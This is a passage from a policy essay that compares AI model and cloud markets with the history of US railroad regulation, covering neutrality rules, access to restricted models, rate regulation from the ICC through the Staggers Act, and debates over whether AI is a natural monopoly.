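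The split would not have helped Windsurf. Anthropic owned few data centers and no search engine, so it could have kept selling both Claude and Claude Code and cut off any customer it liked, unless officials found that it was abusing a dominant position. Protecting application companies this way would require separating models from applications, which would force OpenAI to choose between ChatGPT and the models inside it. A neutrality rule would suit Windsurf's problem better. Separation makes more sense between clouds and models, where a regulator would otherwise have to check how fairly each cloud company shared out its chips. Even there it has a drawback, because Google designs its chips and models to work together.

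Senator Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would also make certain companies separate their AI business from the rest.

### Objections to a neutrality rule

One objection is that companies will build less if they have to share what they build with competitors. The sample bill does not limit prices, so a lab could still charge whatever customers would pay. But the bill would make investing in a lab less valuable to a cloud company or customer that hoped for special treatment in return. Microsoft's early backing for OpenAI, for example, came with an exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. Railroad history does not settle how much such rules discourage building. American railroad building peaked in 1887, the year of the Interstate Commerce Act, and never returned to that pace, but by then many lines already duplicated each other, and the 1890s brought a depression.

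It would also be hard to prove that a lab gives a competitor worse service. A miller could count the freight cars on his siding, but a model's answers vary from one request to the next, and a lab could quietly limit how long the model works on each one. A regulator could test for this by sending the same 10,000 coding tasks through the lab's own tool and through its API, then comparing the speed and the share of tasks completed. Some differences would still be hard to judge. For example, training a model to work especially well with the lab's own tool puts independent tools at a disadvantage, but it also improves the lab's product. The rule would therefore work best against refusals, usage limits, delays and late access to new models.

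Equal prices can also favor a company's own products over its competitors' products, as they did when railroads owned coal mines. Suppose a lab charges every developer $1 for each coding task and sells its own coding tool for $100 a month. A typical subscriber runs 150 tasks a month, which cost the lab $60 in computing, so it makes $40. An independent tool with the same subscriber would owe the lab $150 and would lose $50 if it matched the lab's price. A regulator could require the lab to charge subscribers at least as much as its competitors pay, but subscribers would then pay $150 a month instead of $100 to protect the independent tools.

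A lab might also claim that the rule violates its free speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. But the sample bill regulates which customers a lab serves and on what terms, not what its model writes. A federal appeals court upheld a similar rule for internet providers in 2016, reasoning that they were carrying other people's speech. Another court struck down a later version in 2025 because Congress had not authorized it. The lab's claim would be stronger if the rule forced it to produce political advertising it objected to. The bill could largely avoid this problem by letting each lab publish content rules that apply to every customer.

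Finally, unlike a farmer in a town with one railroad, Windsurf could switch to other models. Anthropic had 40% of business spending on model access in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to the investment firm Menlo Ventures, whose figures Ramzanali and Rajan cite. OpenAI had held half the market two years earlier. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a lab that leads for just a few months can still do lasting damage to its customers. Windsurf's experience supports both sides, because the company survived but some users left within days. Whether or not any lab has lasting market power, a notice period would give its customers time to change models and put little burden on the lab.

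### Dangerous freight and dangerous models

A railroad could safely carry nearly anything a shipper brought, but labs have good reasons not to sell their strongest models to everyone. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one model that Anthropic released in two forms on November 9, 2026. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model for cybersecurity and biomedical research organizations, which must apply for access. A plain duty to serve all customers equally could force Anthropic to sell Mythos to criminals or to withhold it from hospitals and security teams.

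The sample bill has exceptions for foreign adversaries, sanctioned companies and legal orders. Its security exception contains a drafting error. Read literally, it provides only that the neutrality rule does not require a lab to protect against fraud and other malicious activity, when it was presumably meant to let a lab refuse service to protect against them. Even a corrected version might not cover Anthropic's refusals of access to Mythos, because many of the applicants it turns away as a precaution will be honest people whose identity or purpose it cannot verify.

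Railroads faced a version of this problem with explosives. In 1866 a leaking crate of nitroglycerine blew up at the Wells Fargo office in San Francisco and killed several people. In 1872 the Supreme Court held that the company was not liable for the damage to the rest of the building, because it had no reason to suspect what was in the crate. In 1908 Congress told the ICC to write safety rules for explosives, binding every railroad and shipper. Shippers had to pack, label and declare their explosives as prescribed, and common carriers could not take liquid nitroglycerine at all.

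Once those public rules existed, railroads had much less freedom to refuse cargo. Several railroads tried to stop carrying radioactive materials in the 1970s. In 1979 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not refuse a cargo as too dangerous if the shipper had met the federal safety regulations. In 2009 the ICC's successor, the Surface Transportation Board, denied Union Pacific's request to be excused from quoting rates for chlorine shipments from Utah to distant customers who could buy chlorine closer to home.

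A duty to serve could work the same way for restricted models. A public body would write or approve the conditions for access, which might cover the applicant's identity, work, computer security and agreement to let the lab monitor its use of the model. A lab would have to accept any applicant that met the conditions, including competitors, and give a written reason for each refusal. If Anthropic wrote the conditions alone, it could choose ones that only its partners would meet.

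Suppose 50 cybersecurity companies apply for access to Mythos and Anthropic rejects ten. If all ten sell products that compete with Anthropic's own, a regulator should review their applications. If the ten are simply the companies that failed the security check, the access conditions are working as intended.

The comparison with explosives has limits. Dynamite is dangerous whoever ships it, but a request to find flaws in a piece of software may come from the company that wrote it or from a thief. Conditions on access therefore have to cover who the customer is and how they use the model, with checks that continue after the initial one. Senator Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) takes this approach with AI agents, programs that act online for a user. His proposed AI AGENT Act would guarantee them access to certain large online platforms and create an FTC registry of trusted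 agents, from which the agency could quickly remove bad ones. Ramzanali would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, which would similarly let a cloud stay open to all lawful users. Jayapal's framework would instead require government testing and approval of high-risk systems before any release.

Disputes over restricted models also need a different default during review. If a lab cuts off a company like Windsurf from an ordinary model, service should continue during the investigation, because a wrongful cutoff could ruin the company and a few more weeks of service would do little harm. If a lab refuses to sell a restricted model like Mythos, the refusal should stand until the reviewer decides, because one wrong approval could help someone carry out an irreversible attack. A lab also should not have to sell a model as soon as its own researchers start using it, because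 the model may still be in testing. The equal-treatment rule should apply when the lab puts the model into a product it sells.

Union Pacific also worried that a single chlorine accident could bring enormous claims, and a lab required to accept customers could make the same complaint. The law could limit the lab's liability for customers who met the public conditions, if the lab had monitored them as those conditions required. The law could also let the lab require insurance, as long as the lab required the same of every customer doing similar work.

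## Railroad rate regulation from 1906 to deregulation in 1980

A rule that requires a company to treat its customers equally does not stop it from overcharging all of them. After 1897, the ICC could reject a railroad's rate but not set a new one. Congress gave it that power in 1906 and kept expanding its control over prices for decades. Congress began to remove those controls in 1976, when bankrupt railroads ran a large part of the network.

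### Maximum rates and suspended increases

The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the ICC replace an unreasonable rate with a maximum rate after a shipper's complaint and a hearing. The new rate could take effect after 30 days unless a court blocked it. This shifted the burden of going to court to the railroads from the ICC, which previously had to sue any railroad that ignored its orders.

The Act also let the ICC prescribe how railroads kept their books and banned them from keeping any other set. Otherwise, a railroad could hide profits from the commission by recording investments as repairs. If it spent $100,000 on a new bridge and recorded the money as repairs, its reported profit for the year fell by $100,000. If it recorded the bridge as an investment, the cost reduced profit by a few thousand dollars a year over the bridge's life. Uniform accounts also made it harder for managers to deceive shareholders,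 according to *The Interstate Commerce Commission and the Railroads*, an article from the period.

Until 1910, a railroad could still raise a rate and collect the extra money while the ICC investigated. The Mann-Elkins Act of that year let the commission suspend a proposed increase for up to ten months and made the railroad prove that the increase was reasonable.

Eastern railroads asked for a 10% rate increase that same year. Louis Brandeis, the shippers' lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, conceded that they needed more money but said they could save $1 million a day through "scientific management," the engineer Frederick Taylor's methods for reorganizing work. The ICC refused the increase. In a 1997 article discussed in The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads*, the journalist Phillip Longman argues that Brandeis had no basis for the figure, because Taylor had developed his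 methods in factories and railroad work was very different.

### The cost-of-service formula

To judge whether a price is too high, a regulator needs to know how much money the company should take in. The usual formula is:

Revenue allowed = operating cost + depreciation + (rate of return × rate base)

Operating cost covers wages, fuel, repairs and taxes. Depreciation is the year's share of the cost of equipment that wears out. The rate base is the value of the property on which the company may earn a return, and the rate of return is the percentage of that value that its lenders and shareholders receive.

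A hypothetical small railroad carries a million tons a year on property worth $5 million, with an allowed return of 6%. Its allowed revenue is $1 million, or $1 a ton. The table shows what happens when its operating costs rise by 10%.

| | Before costs rise | Costs rise, price stays the same | Costs rise, price rises too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $600,000 | $660,000 | $660,000 |
| Depreciation | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
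| Left for investors | $300,000 | $240,000 | $300,000 |
| Return on $5 million | 6% | 4.8% | 6% |
| Price per ton | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.06 |

If the regulator suspends the six-cent increase for ten months and then approves it, the railroad permanently loses $50,000. Such delays matter far more when costs rise every year than when they are steady.

The formula limited only a railroad's total revenue. Railroads carried hundreds of kinds of freight over the same track, and no calculation can show how much of the track's cost belongs to coal and how much to furniture. The ICC had to decide how much each kind of shipper should contribute. The ICC also could not simply apply the formula one railroad at a time, because competing lines between the same two cities had to charge about the same price. Such formulas were easier to apply to electric companies with local monopolies.

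### What a railroad is worth

The rate base, the value of the property on which a railroad was entitled to earn a return, caused the most trouble. In 1893 Nebraska cut freight rates within the state by about 30% on average, and the railroads' shareholders sued. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), holding that a railroad had a constitutional right to a fair return on the fair value of its property. Justice Harlan listed factors a court should consider in finding that value, including the original and present costs of construction, the market value of the company's shares and bonds, and probable earnings under the new rates, but he did not say how much weight each deserved.

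Two of those measures make the reasoning circular, because share prices and earnings both depend on the rates the court is judging. Suppose investors want a 6% return. If the railroad in the example earns $300,000, they will pay $5 million for it, and its rates look fair because $300,000 is 6% of $5 million. If it doubles its profit by overcharging, they will pay $10 million, and the higher rates look fair too because $600,000 is 6% of $10 million. A rate cut that halved the profit would also pass the test.

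The cost of replacing a railroad does not depend on its rates, but it changes with the price of steel and labor. Wholesale prices in the United States more than doubled between 1914 and 1920. A line that cost $5 million to build might have cost $10 million to replace by then, and its owners could have claimed twice the profit without investing another dollar.

Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin believed that railroads had issued far more stocks and bonds than their property was worth, and that an accurate valuation would justify lower rates. In 1913 Congress ordered the ICC to value every railroad in the country. Its engineers measured the embankments and counted the ties and bridges on about 250,000 miles of line. For each railroad they estimated the original cost and the cost of rebuilding it, both with and without a deduction for wear. The work took about two decades. In 1920 the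 commission adopted a provisional total of $18.9 billion, not far below the $20 billion in the companies' own books, which did little to support La Follette's claim.

The Supreme Court ended the constitutional problem in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944). The commission, which regulated gas sold between states, had valued a West Virginia company's property at about $33.7 million, based on what the company had spent. The company claimed $66 million, based partly on current prices. The Court upheld the lower figure, reasoning that fair value was "the end product of the process of rate-making not the starting point." Judges should look at the overall result, whatever method the regulator had used. The return had to match what investors could earn on similar risks elsewhere and be high enough for the company to keep raising money.

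After *Hope*, a regulator could take the rate base from the company's accounts, where the recorded cost of a bridge does not depend on what the company charges to cross it. Regulators and companies still argue about what percentage return investors need, but they can do so without estimating the cost of rebuilding a railroad.

### Did refused increases starve the railroads?

The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the ICC ruined a healthy industry in the decade before 1917. Reason's *Back on Track* (1992) notes that the Hepburn Act is central to his account. In that account, costs rose while the commission held rates down, and investors stopped supplying money. The railroads then had too little track and equipment to handle wartime traffic, and the government had to take them over at the end of 1917.

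Much of the financial record supports him. According to Schiffman, average rates fell 0.34% a year from 1910 to 1916 while general prices rose 4.8% a year. Growth in railroads' long-term debt slowed from 6.3% a year in the previous decade to 2.6%, and the money raised by selling shares also grew more slowly. Total dividends fell 2.8% a year. Schiffman calculates that railroads would have paid significantly higher dividends if rates had kept up with prices.

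Investors also blamed the commission. *Railroad Revisionists Revisited* (Mullin 2000) uses an event study, which compares a share's price movement around a piece of news with the rest of the market's. Several of the ICC's refusals caused significant losses for railroad shareholders. Railroad shares rose sharply when the government took over the railroads, which suggests that investors expected better treatment under government operation than under regulation. The result is evidence against Gabriel Kolko's view that regulation served the railroads, at least for these years.

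But other evidence suggests that the refusals alone did not cause the breakdown of 1917. Prices rose only about 3% a year until 1915 and then 17.6% in 1916, so much of the gap between rates and prices opened in a single year. That year was also the railroads' most profitable. Cunningham (1929) reports in *Transportation* that their net operating income fell from $805 million in the year to June 1910 to $679 million in the year to June 1915, then reached $1,058 million in 1916, a return of well over 6%. The commission had also partly relented, letting eastern railroads raise many rates by 5% at the end of 1914.

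Cunningham blamed the decline partly on the refusals but also gave other causes. Traffic grew more slowly after 1910, so railroads could not spread their fixed costs over as many extra tons. In 1916 and 1917 weapons factories outbid them for money, steel and workers, and a higher freight rate would have helped only a little. The congestion of 1917 came largely from a rush of war freight to the Atlantic ports and confusion over which shipments should go first. Once the government ran all the railroads as one system, it cleared the congestion within a few months, too soon for new construction to have made much difference.

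Martin is right that the ICC made railroads a worse investment. Their net income rose 2.4% a year from 1910 to 1916, but prices rose 4.8% a year, so its purchasing power fell about 13%. His account of 1917 is weaker, because even well-financed railroads would have struggled to send a whole war's freight through a few ports.

### The Transportation Act of 1920

Under government control, wages and the price of materials rose faster than revenue. Operating costs took 70.6% of revenue before the takeover and 85.6% by the end of 1919. When Congress returned the railroads to their owners in March 1920, it told the ICC to set rates that would let the railroads as a group earn a fair return, provided their managers were honest and efficient. The target was 5.5% of the value of the railroads' property, and the commission could raise it to 6% to pay for improvements. In the summer of 1920, the ICC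 approved freight increases of 25% to 40%.

Congress had to regulate strong and weak railroads that often served the same cities. Suppose two competing lines each have property worth $10 million. The strong one carries a million tons a year and the weak one half a million. To earn 6%, or $600,000, the weak line needs to charge $1.20 a ton above its running costs. At the same price, the strong line earns $1.2 million, or 12%. A price that limited the strong line to 6% would leave the weak one with 3%.

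The 1920 Act tried to solve this in several ways. The ICC could now set minimum rates as well as maximum ones, so that strong railroads could not undercut weak ones. Railroads could pool traffic, which Congress had banned in 1887, if the commission approved. The recapture clause required a railroad that earned more than 6% to put half of the excess into its own reserve and pay the other half to the ICC, which would lend the money to railroads that needed it. In the example, the strong line would pay the ICC $300,000 a year.

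Recapture brought in little money, partly because few railroads earned enough to owe any. On the ICC's valuation, large railroads earned 3.33% in 1921 and 5.22% in 1923. Railroads that did owe money disputed the value of their property. If the strong line could show that replacing its property would cost $20 million, its return fell from 12% to 6% and it owed nothing.

The dispute reached the Supreme Court in *St. Louis & O'Fallon Ry. Co.* (1929), a case about a short coal-hauling railroad in Illinois. The majority threw out the ICC's recapture order because the commission had ignored the current cost of rebuilding the line. The justices did not say how much weight that cost should get, so the commission could expect the same fight with every other railroad that owed money. Brandeis, by then a justice, dissented. Congress repealed the recapture clause in 1933, during the Depression, and returned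 the money.

Congress also told the ICC to plan how to merge the country's railroads into a limited number of systems, each combining strong and weak lines so that all the systems would earn similar returns. The commission published its final plan for about 20 systems in December 1929, two months after the stock market crash. It could not order any railroad to merge, and taking on weak lines would have cost the strong railroads' shareholders money. Companies proposed the mergers they wanted and ignored the rest. In 1940, Congress dropped the requirement that mergers follow a plan.

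The railroads did well during most of the 1920s despite these failures. They spent almost $6 billion on track and equipment from 1920 to 1927, mostly to increase the capacity of existing routes. Their revenue barely grew over the decade, but operating expenses fell 2.9% a year and net income rose 8.2% a year. So rate control did not prevent heavy investment when costs were falling.

### Trucks and rigid rates

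Railroads had long charged more for valuable goods than for cheap ones, even when both cost the same to carry. A shipper of radios could easily absorb a high rate, while a shipper of gravel could not. The profits on valuable goods paid for much of the track. From the 1920s, trucks began taking this freight, using roads that the public paid for.

The railroads' fixed costs remained when trucks took their traffic. Suppose half of the small railroad's $600,000 operating cost stays the same however much it carries. If trucks take a fifth of its million tons, the formula gives a new price of about $1.18 a ton. If that increase drives away another 200,000 tons, the price rises to $1.47. The formula still allows investors a 6% return, but soon the railroad will be unable to earn it at any price.

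A company in that position would normally cut prices on freight it might lose to trucks or barges, close its emptiest lines, and perhaps merge. Each step usually needed the ICC's approval. In 1935 Congress also put much of the trucking industry under the commission, which then had to look after the railroads' competitors as well. *Remembering Regulatory Misadventures* (Wilson, 2019), a speech by a Federal Trade Commission member arguing against similar rules for technology companies, describes two cases.

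The Southern Railway built a much larger and more efficient grain car, called "Big John," and asked to cut its grain rates by 60%. The ICC delayed the cut and then allowed only 53.5%, to protect the barges that also carried grain. The dispute lasted four years.

In the other case, two railroads wanted to carry steel ingot molds from the Pittsburgh area to Kentucky for $5.11 a ton, the same as the competing barge and truck service. Each ton would have added $4.69 to the railroads' costs, leaving 42 cents toward their track. The ICC refused in 1965 because the railroads' full cost, including a share of the track, was $7.59 a ton, compared with $5.19 for the barge and truck service. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1968. The decision kept the traffic with the service that had the lower full cost, but the railroads had to pay for their track whether or not they carried the molds.

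Mergers could take even longer. In 1963, the Union Pacific and the Southern Pacific asked the ICC to let them divide up the struggling Rock Island railroad. Buck reports that the ICC took ten years to respond with a nonbinding proposal. The Rock Island went bankrupt two years later.

By the late 1970s, bankrupt companies operated more than a fifth of the nation's track. Railroads had put off $5.4 billion of maintenance, and bad track forced trains to slow down on nearly one sixth of the network. Railroads earned a rate of return of about 2.5%, compared with 15% in manufacturing. Levin (1981), in *Regulation, Barriers to Exit, and the Investment Behavior of Railroads*, found that since the Second World War railroad profits had been lower than those of any manufacturing industry.

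Trucks did more than the ICC to cause the decline, as Buck argues, and some of the worst losses were in the Northeast, where heavy industry was shrinking. Railroads also made mistakes, such as paying firemen to ride diesel locomotives, which had no fire to tend. But Meyer and Morton, in *The U.S. Railroad Industry in the Post-World War II Period*, calculated that railroads in the supposedly prosperous South and West also earned only about 3.6%. Regulation made the decline worse by preventing railroads from adapting to it.

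### The Staggers Act

By the 1970s, economists of both parties favored deregulation, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who thought the ICC was helping carriers fix prices. A 1976 law loosened some controls, and President Jimmy Carter signed the Staggers Rail Act in October 1980.

Under the Staggers Act, the ICC could limit a rate only if the railroad faced no effective competition for that freight. Railroads and shippers could sign confidential contracts, which the commission could not review. Railroads could also abandon unprofitable lines much faster. They still had to serve any customer who made a reasonable request, but they could now negotiate the price for most freight.

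The table shows how the industry changed.

| Measure | 1980 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Largest railroads (Class I) | 40 | 6 in 2025 |
| Miles of line | About 165,000 | About 91,000 in 2022 |
| Ton-miles carried per employee | About 2 million | About 8.7 million in 2000 |
| Average rate per ton-mile, adjusted for inflation | 100 | About 56 in 2019 |

A ton-mile is one ton moved one mile. The number of Class I railroads fell mostly because of mergers, and partly because the revenue threshold for the category rose. The figure for rates comes from *Common Carrier Reforms to Promote a Healthy Market in the Rail Industry* by ICLE, a research group that favors lighter regulation. Profits also recovered, and the largest railroads earned $344 billion from 2010 to 2023.

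The 1980 Act does not account for the whole 44% fall in rates. The average rate per ton-mile falls when railroads carry more coal over longer distances, even if no customer's price changes. Coal from Wyoming became a huge business in these years. Congress also deregulated trucking in 1980, which made trucks cheaper and forced railroads to match them. Research that Wilson cites found that most rail prices rose at first but were lower by 1988, after railroads had cut their costs. That timing suggests that the gains came from efficiency, and that competition led railroads to pass much of them on to shippers.

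Shippers have done less well since about 2000. Rail rates rose almost 30% after inflation between 2005 and 2022, according to Buck. The National Academies' *Modernizing Freight Rail Regulation* (2015) also found rising real rates, along with service disruptions that were sometimes widespread. By then two railroads dominated the West and two dominated the East.

Investors pressed these railroads to cut their operating costs to 60% of revenue or less, and most adopted "precision scheduled railroading," which runs fewer and longer trains with fewer workers. The eastern railroad CSX began the change in 2017. Its capital spending fell 36% between 2016 and 2018, and it cut its workforce by 16%. Trains slowed in the summer of 2017, and some factories nearly shut while they waited for shipments that were weeks late. CSX's operating costs still fell from 69.2% of revenue to 60.3% between 2016 and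 2018, so a regulator that looked only at profits would have judged the change a success.

Shippers and their critics dispute how many shippers have no alternative to a single railroad. A shippers' association argued in 2015 that a single railroad served 78% of freight stations. ICLE replies that most freight could go by truck, barge or another railroad, and that captive traffic is small and shrinking. The shippers' figure overstates the problem, because a factory served by one railroad may also be able to use trucks. But ICLE relies partly on a 2009 government study, which came before many of the price increases. Whether a shipper has an alternative depends heavily on what it ships. A mine, for example, cannot realistically move a million tons of coal a year by truck.

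### What federal review still does

The Surface Transportation Board (STB) took over from the ICC in 1996. A shipper can ask it to review a rate only if it has no contract with the railroad, has no effective alternative, and pays at least 180% of the variable cost, meaning the cost that rises with each extra shipment. If moving a ton of chemicals adds $20 to a railroad's costs, the Board cannot review any rate below $36.

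In the largest cases, the shipper then has to design an imaginary railroad on paper. The real railroad is charging too much if an efficient new line serving that shipper and some of its neighbors could cover all its costs, including a return for investors, at a lower price. The test avoids valuing the actual railroad, but engineers and economists can spend years and millions of dollars on the imaginary one. Shippers brought only 52 rate cases between 1996 and early 2022. By a 2010 government estimate, between 75% and 85% of rail traffic was outside the Board's authority over rates.

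The Board has acted faster when trains failed to arrive. In late 2022 it ordered the Union Pacific to deliver grain to Foster Farms, a California poultry company that was running short of feed. In 2023 it ordered BNSF, the other big western railroad, to carry 4.2 million tons of coal for a mining company owned by the Navajo Nation, and another million if it had the capacity. BNSF objected that this took trains away from other customers, and the two sides later settled.

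Merger review now matters more than rate review, because few large railroads remain. The Board allowed the Union Pacific to buy the Southern Pacific in 1996, dismissing fears about concentration in the West as "greatly overstated." The combined railroad had several crashes and severe congestion the next year. The Board suspended large mergers in 2000 and then wrote stricter rules requiring big railroads to show that a merger would improve competition.

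Union Pacific's plan to buy Norfolk Southern for $85 billion is the first real test of those rules. The merger would create the largest railroad company in American history and the first to cross the whole country (Baratta, 2026, *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America's Biggest Rail Merger*). The companies filed their first application in December 2025 and later had to revise it. On May 28, 2026, the Board put its review on hold and asked for more information. On July 27, the companies offered customers new commitments on prices, service and oversight (Union Pacific, 2026). The Board set a schedule in August, and Union Pacific announced in September that the Board had unanimously refused to dismiss the application. *Ya Gotta Read All The Comments* (Mathews, 2026) counts more than 130 filings in the first round of detailed comments by November 20.

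Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern say their merger would take freight from long-haul trucks by creating a single coast-to-coast railroad, so shipments would no longer change railroads in the middle of the country. Several shippers' associations, two unions and the competing railroads BNSF and CPKC oppose the deal, according to Progressive Railroading's *Everybody's got opinions* (2026). The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges Regulators to Block Union Pacific–Norfolk Southern Mega-Merger* predicts higher costs and worse service.

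The two networks barely overlap, so few customers would go from two railroads to one. The bigger danger is to shippers who now have a choice for only part of a trip. An Ohio factory served only by Norfolk Southern can send goods to Los Angeles by transferring them near Chicago to either Union Pacific or BNSF, which compete for the western half of the trip. After the merger, the railroad serving the factory would also own one of the western lines. It could charge so much for the trip to Chicago that using BNSF from there would never make sense.

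The Board could approve the merger on condition that the combined company keep offering a reasonable price to Chicago. It would then have to decide, year after year, what price is reasonable, and the railroad would have an incentive to set it high.

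## Whether AI prices could be regulated in the same way

Federal officials now review rail prices only for shippers with no contract and no realistic alternative. Some legal scholars think AI companies have enough power over their customers to need public control, possibly including price controls. Others think price controls would damage AI much as they damaged the railroads.

### The case for treating AI as a utility

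OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water," as Sitaraman notes. A local electric company usually needs a regulator's approval to raise its prices, and American governments have applied utility rules to many other businesses, including wharves, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths. Sitaraman says these businesses had common traits but never had to meet a fixed set of criteria. They usually sold a service that other businesses needed, and competition didn't protect their customers because one or a few firms could serve everyone most cheaply, the service grew more valuable as more people joined, or some customers had no practical way to leave.

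Narechania and Sitaraman looked for concentration at each level of the AI supply chain. They found that a few companies dominate important parts of chip production, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. High training costs limit the number of companies that can build leading models. New applications appear daily, but most depend on the few companies that supply chips, cloud computing and models.

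Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning tends toward natural monopoly, mainly because of training costs. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and one cent to answer each question. A company that answers 10 billion questions spends two cents per question. If two companies train similar models and answer 5 billion questions each, each spends three cents per question. He also argued that the first company to attract customers collects data from them before any competitor can, uses the data to improve its model, and so attracts more customers.

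Narechania and Sitaraman expect an unregulated oligopoly to charge too much, favor its own products, copy its customers' ideas and make it hard for them to leave. They argue that AI can be regulated despite its rapid change because the supply chain keeps roughly the same structure as the models improve. They think waiting gives the companies time to build political power that they could use to block regulation.

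Rate regulation is only one of the tools they discuss. The others include separating businesses at different levels of AI, equal-access rules, rules requiring products to work together, public alternatives, and cooperative governance, under which a company's profits would go to its users. Sitaraman stresses that utility regulation never followed a single blueprint, so one has to ask which levels need rules and which tools suit each.

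In a 2025 talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali compared chips, the cloud, models and applications to coal, railroads, plants and manufacturing. For the cloud, he recommended equal access, interoperability and, if necessary, separation, none of which requires an official to set the price of an hour of computing.

### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib argue that the companies selling general-purpose models are not a natural monopoly and probably will not become one. They leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis and accept that those markets look considerably more concentrated.

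Goldstein and Salib start from the premise that training costs are small compared with the market. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion, while answering users cost OpenAI about $5 billion a year and its 2025 revenue was expected to pass $13 billion. This comparison understates fixed costs because labs also pay for experiments that never become products. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training. If answering users cost $5 billion, research and training would have cost about as much, making fixed costs about half the computing bill, rather than the sixth implied by a $1 billion training cost. A market of that size can still support several companies, but entry costs more than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

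Goldstein and Salib rely more on fast followers, companies that build nearly equal models a few months later. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published V3, a much better model whose training run cost just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research behind the cheap method. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method for about $5 million.

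They give two reasons to expect fast followers to keep up. Better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. Extra computing also brings diminishing gains, so a company that spends a tenth as much as the leader ends up with a model that is only somewhat worse. If the cost of laying railroad track had halved every eight months, they argue, a line that cost $8 million would have cost a competitor $1 million two years later, and the waste from building a second line would soon have been trivial.

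The comparison has a weakness because followers learn partly from the leaders, sometimes by training on a leading model's answers (distillation). A lab that sold its best model only to selected customers could slow the followers down. Some customers also need the best model available. A software company whose competitors use it may not be able to wait six months for a cheap copy.

Goldstein and Salib argue that user data has lost much of its value. Labs once improved models mainly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Progress depends on engineers who design good problems, which doesn't require millions of users. Too much training on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its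 models became excessively flattering. Google's history also supports their argument. In 2017 it had the money, the computers and the research breakthrough behind today's language models, but two startups still overtook it.

Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again as models learn jobs that engineers cannot simulate well, such as an electrician's. Coding tools may already be an example, because a programmer who accepts or rejects a suggested change gives the lab useful feedback on a real task.

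They also point out that customers like different things about different models. Someone who prefers Claude's writing and ChatGPT's mathematics may pay for both, even if one is cheaper or better on average.

Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power is useful. A patent, for example, rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly. Companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they cannot profit from them. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt won a Nobel Prize in 2025 for work on this tradeoff. A lab with the best model can charge extra for a few months until its competitors catch up, which may be close to ideal, and a price cap would remove that reward. Goldstein and Salib would therefore have the government do nothing for now, even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly.

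Narechania and Sitaraman think the current market may be holding back innovation by companies that build on the models. Ramzanali (2026) gives an example from telephone regulation in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*. In 1968 federal regulators ruled that AT&T could not keep other companies' equipment off its network, and new products followed, including the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem. The ruling opened the network without capping the price of a call. Price caps may discourage a lab from building its next model while access rules encourage its customers to invent things, so both sides could be right. Goldstein and Salib aim their strongest criticism at a system in which one approved company dominates and officials control its price and quality. Most of the tools that Narechania and Sitaraman list would not create such a system.

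### Prices and market shares in 2026

Goldstein and Salib's prediction that competition would keep driving prices down has held up well. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI charged $10 for each million tokens (word fragments) that customers sent to its o3 model. That August, it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model. According to dtfrankly's *AI Inference Is Becoming a Utility*, an unsigned blog post, the price of GPT-4's level of performance fell from $30 per million tokens in March 2023 to 10 cents in March 2026, or about 85% a year. Zhang, Zhang and Xu measured a slower fall of about 70% a year on the OpenRouter marketplace, but even that rate would have cut $30 to 81 cents over the same three years.

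Such figures make the market look a little better than it is, because they track the price of old capabilities while many customers keep moving to the newest model. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a customer can pay less per token but more per task.

Open models, which anyone can download, have also stayed close to closed ones. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, the gap between the best open and closed models shrank from 8% to 1.7% in one year, according to a 2025 Stanford report that dtfrankly cites. Votes on short answers are a poor guide to how well a model does work that takes several hours, and in late 2026 the best open models were still some months behind. But Ornn estimates that open models cost far less per task.

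Market shares support both sides. OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from half to 27% in two years, and a natural monopolist would not lose share like that. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of that spending in 2025. American antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares. The squares for these three alone total 2,770, and under the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The market for models is an oligopoly in which the leader keeps changing and prices keep falling.

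The price of computing has moved the other way, and Nvidia's H100 chip now rents for more than it did in late 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 61% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026. Rising rents do not prove that cloud companies are abusing market power, because demand for chips was outrunning supply. The cloud is also not obviously a natural monopoly. If five data center campuses cost five times as much as one, as Van Nieuwerburgh assumes, five owners could build them as cheaply as one.

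A price cap during a shortage would also leave cloud companies to decide which customers get chips. If chips rent for $2.35 and the cap is $1.70, more customers will want chips than a company can supply. A company that also sells its own models would then have more opportunities for favoritism.

AI models do not look like a natural monopoly at the end of 2026, and the case for regulating cloud providers is stronger. But Sitaraman's case for utility rules also covers oligopolies and markets where customers cannot leave.

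### Pricing a one-gigawatt campus

Suppose Congress decided to regulate computing prices anyway, using the old cost-of-service formula of operating costs, depreciation and a return on the company's property.

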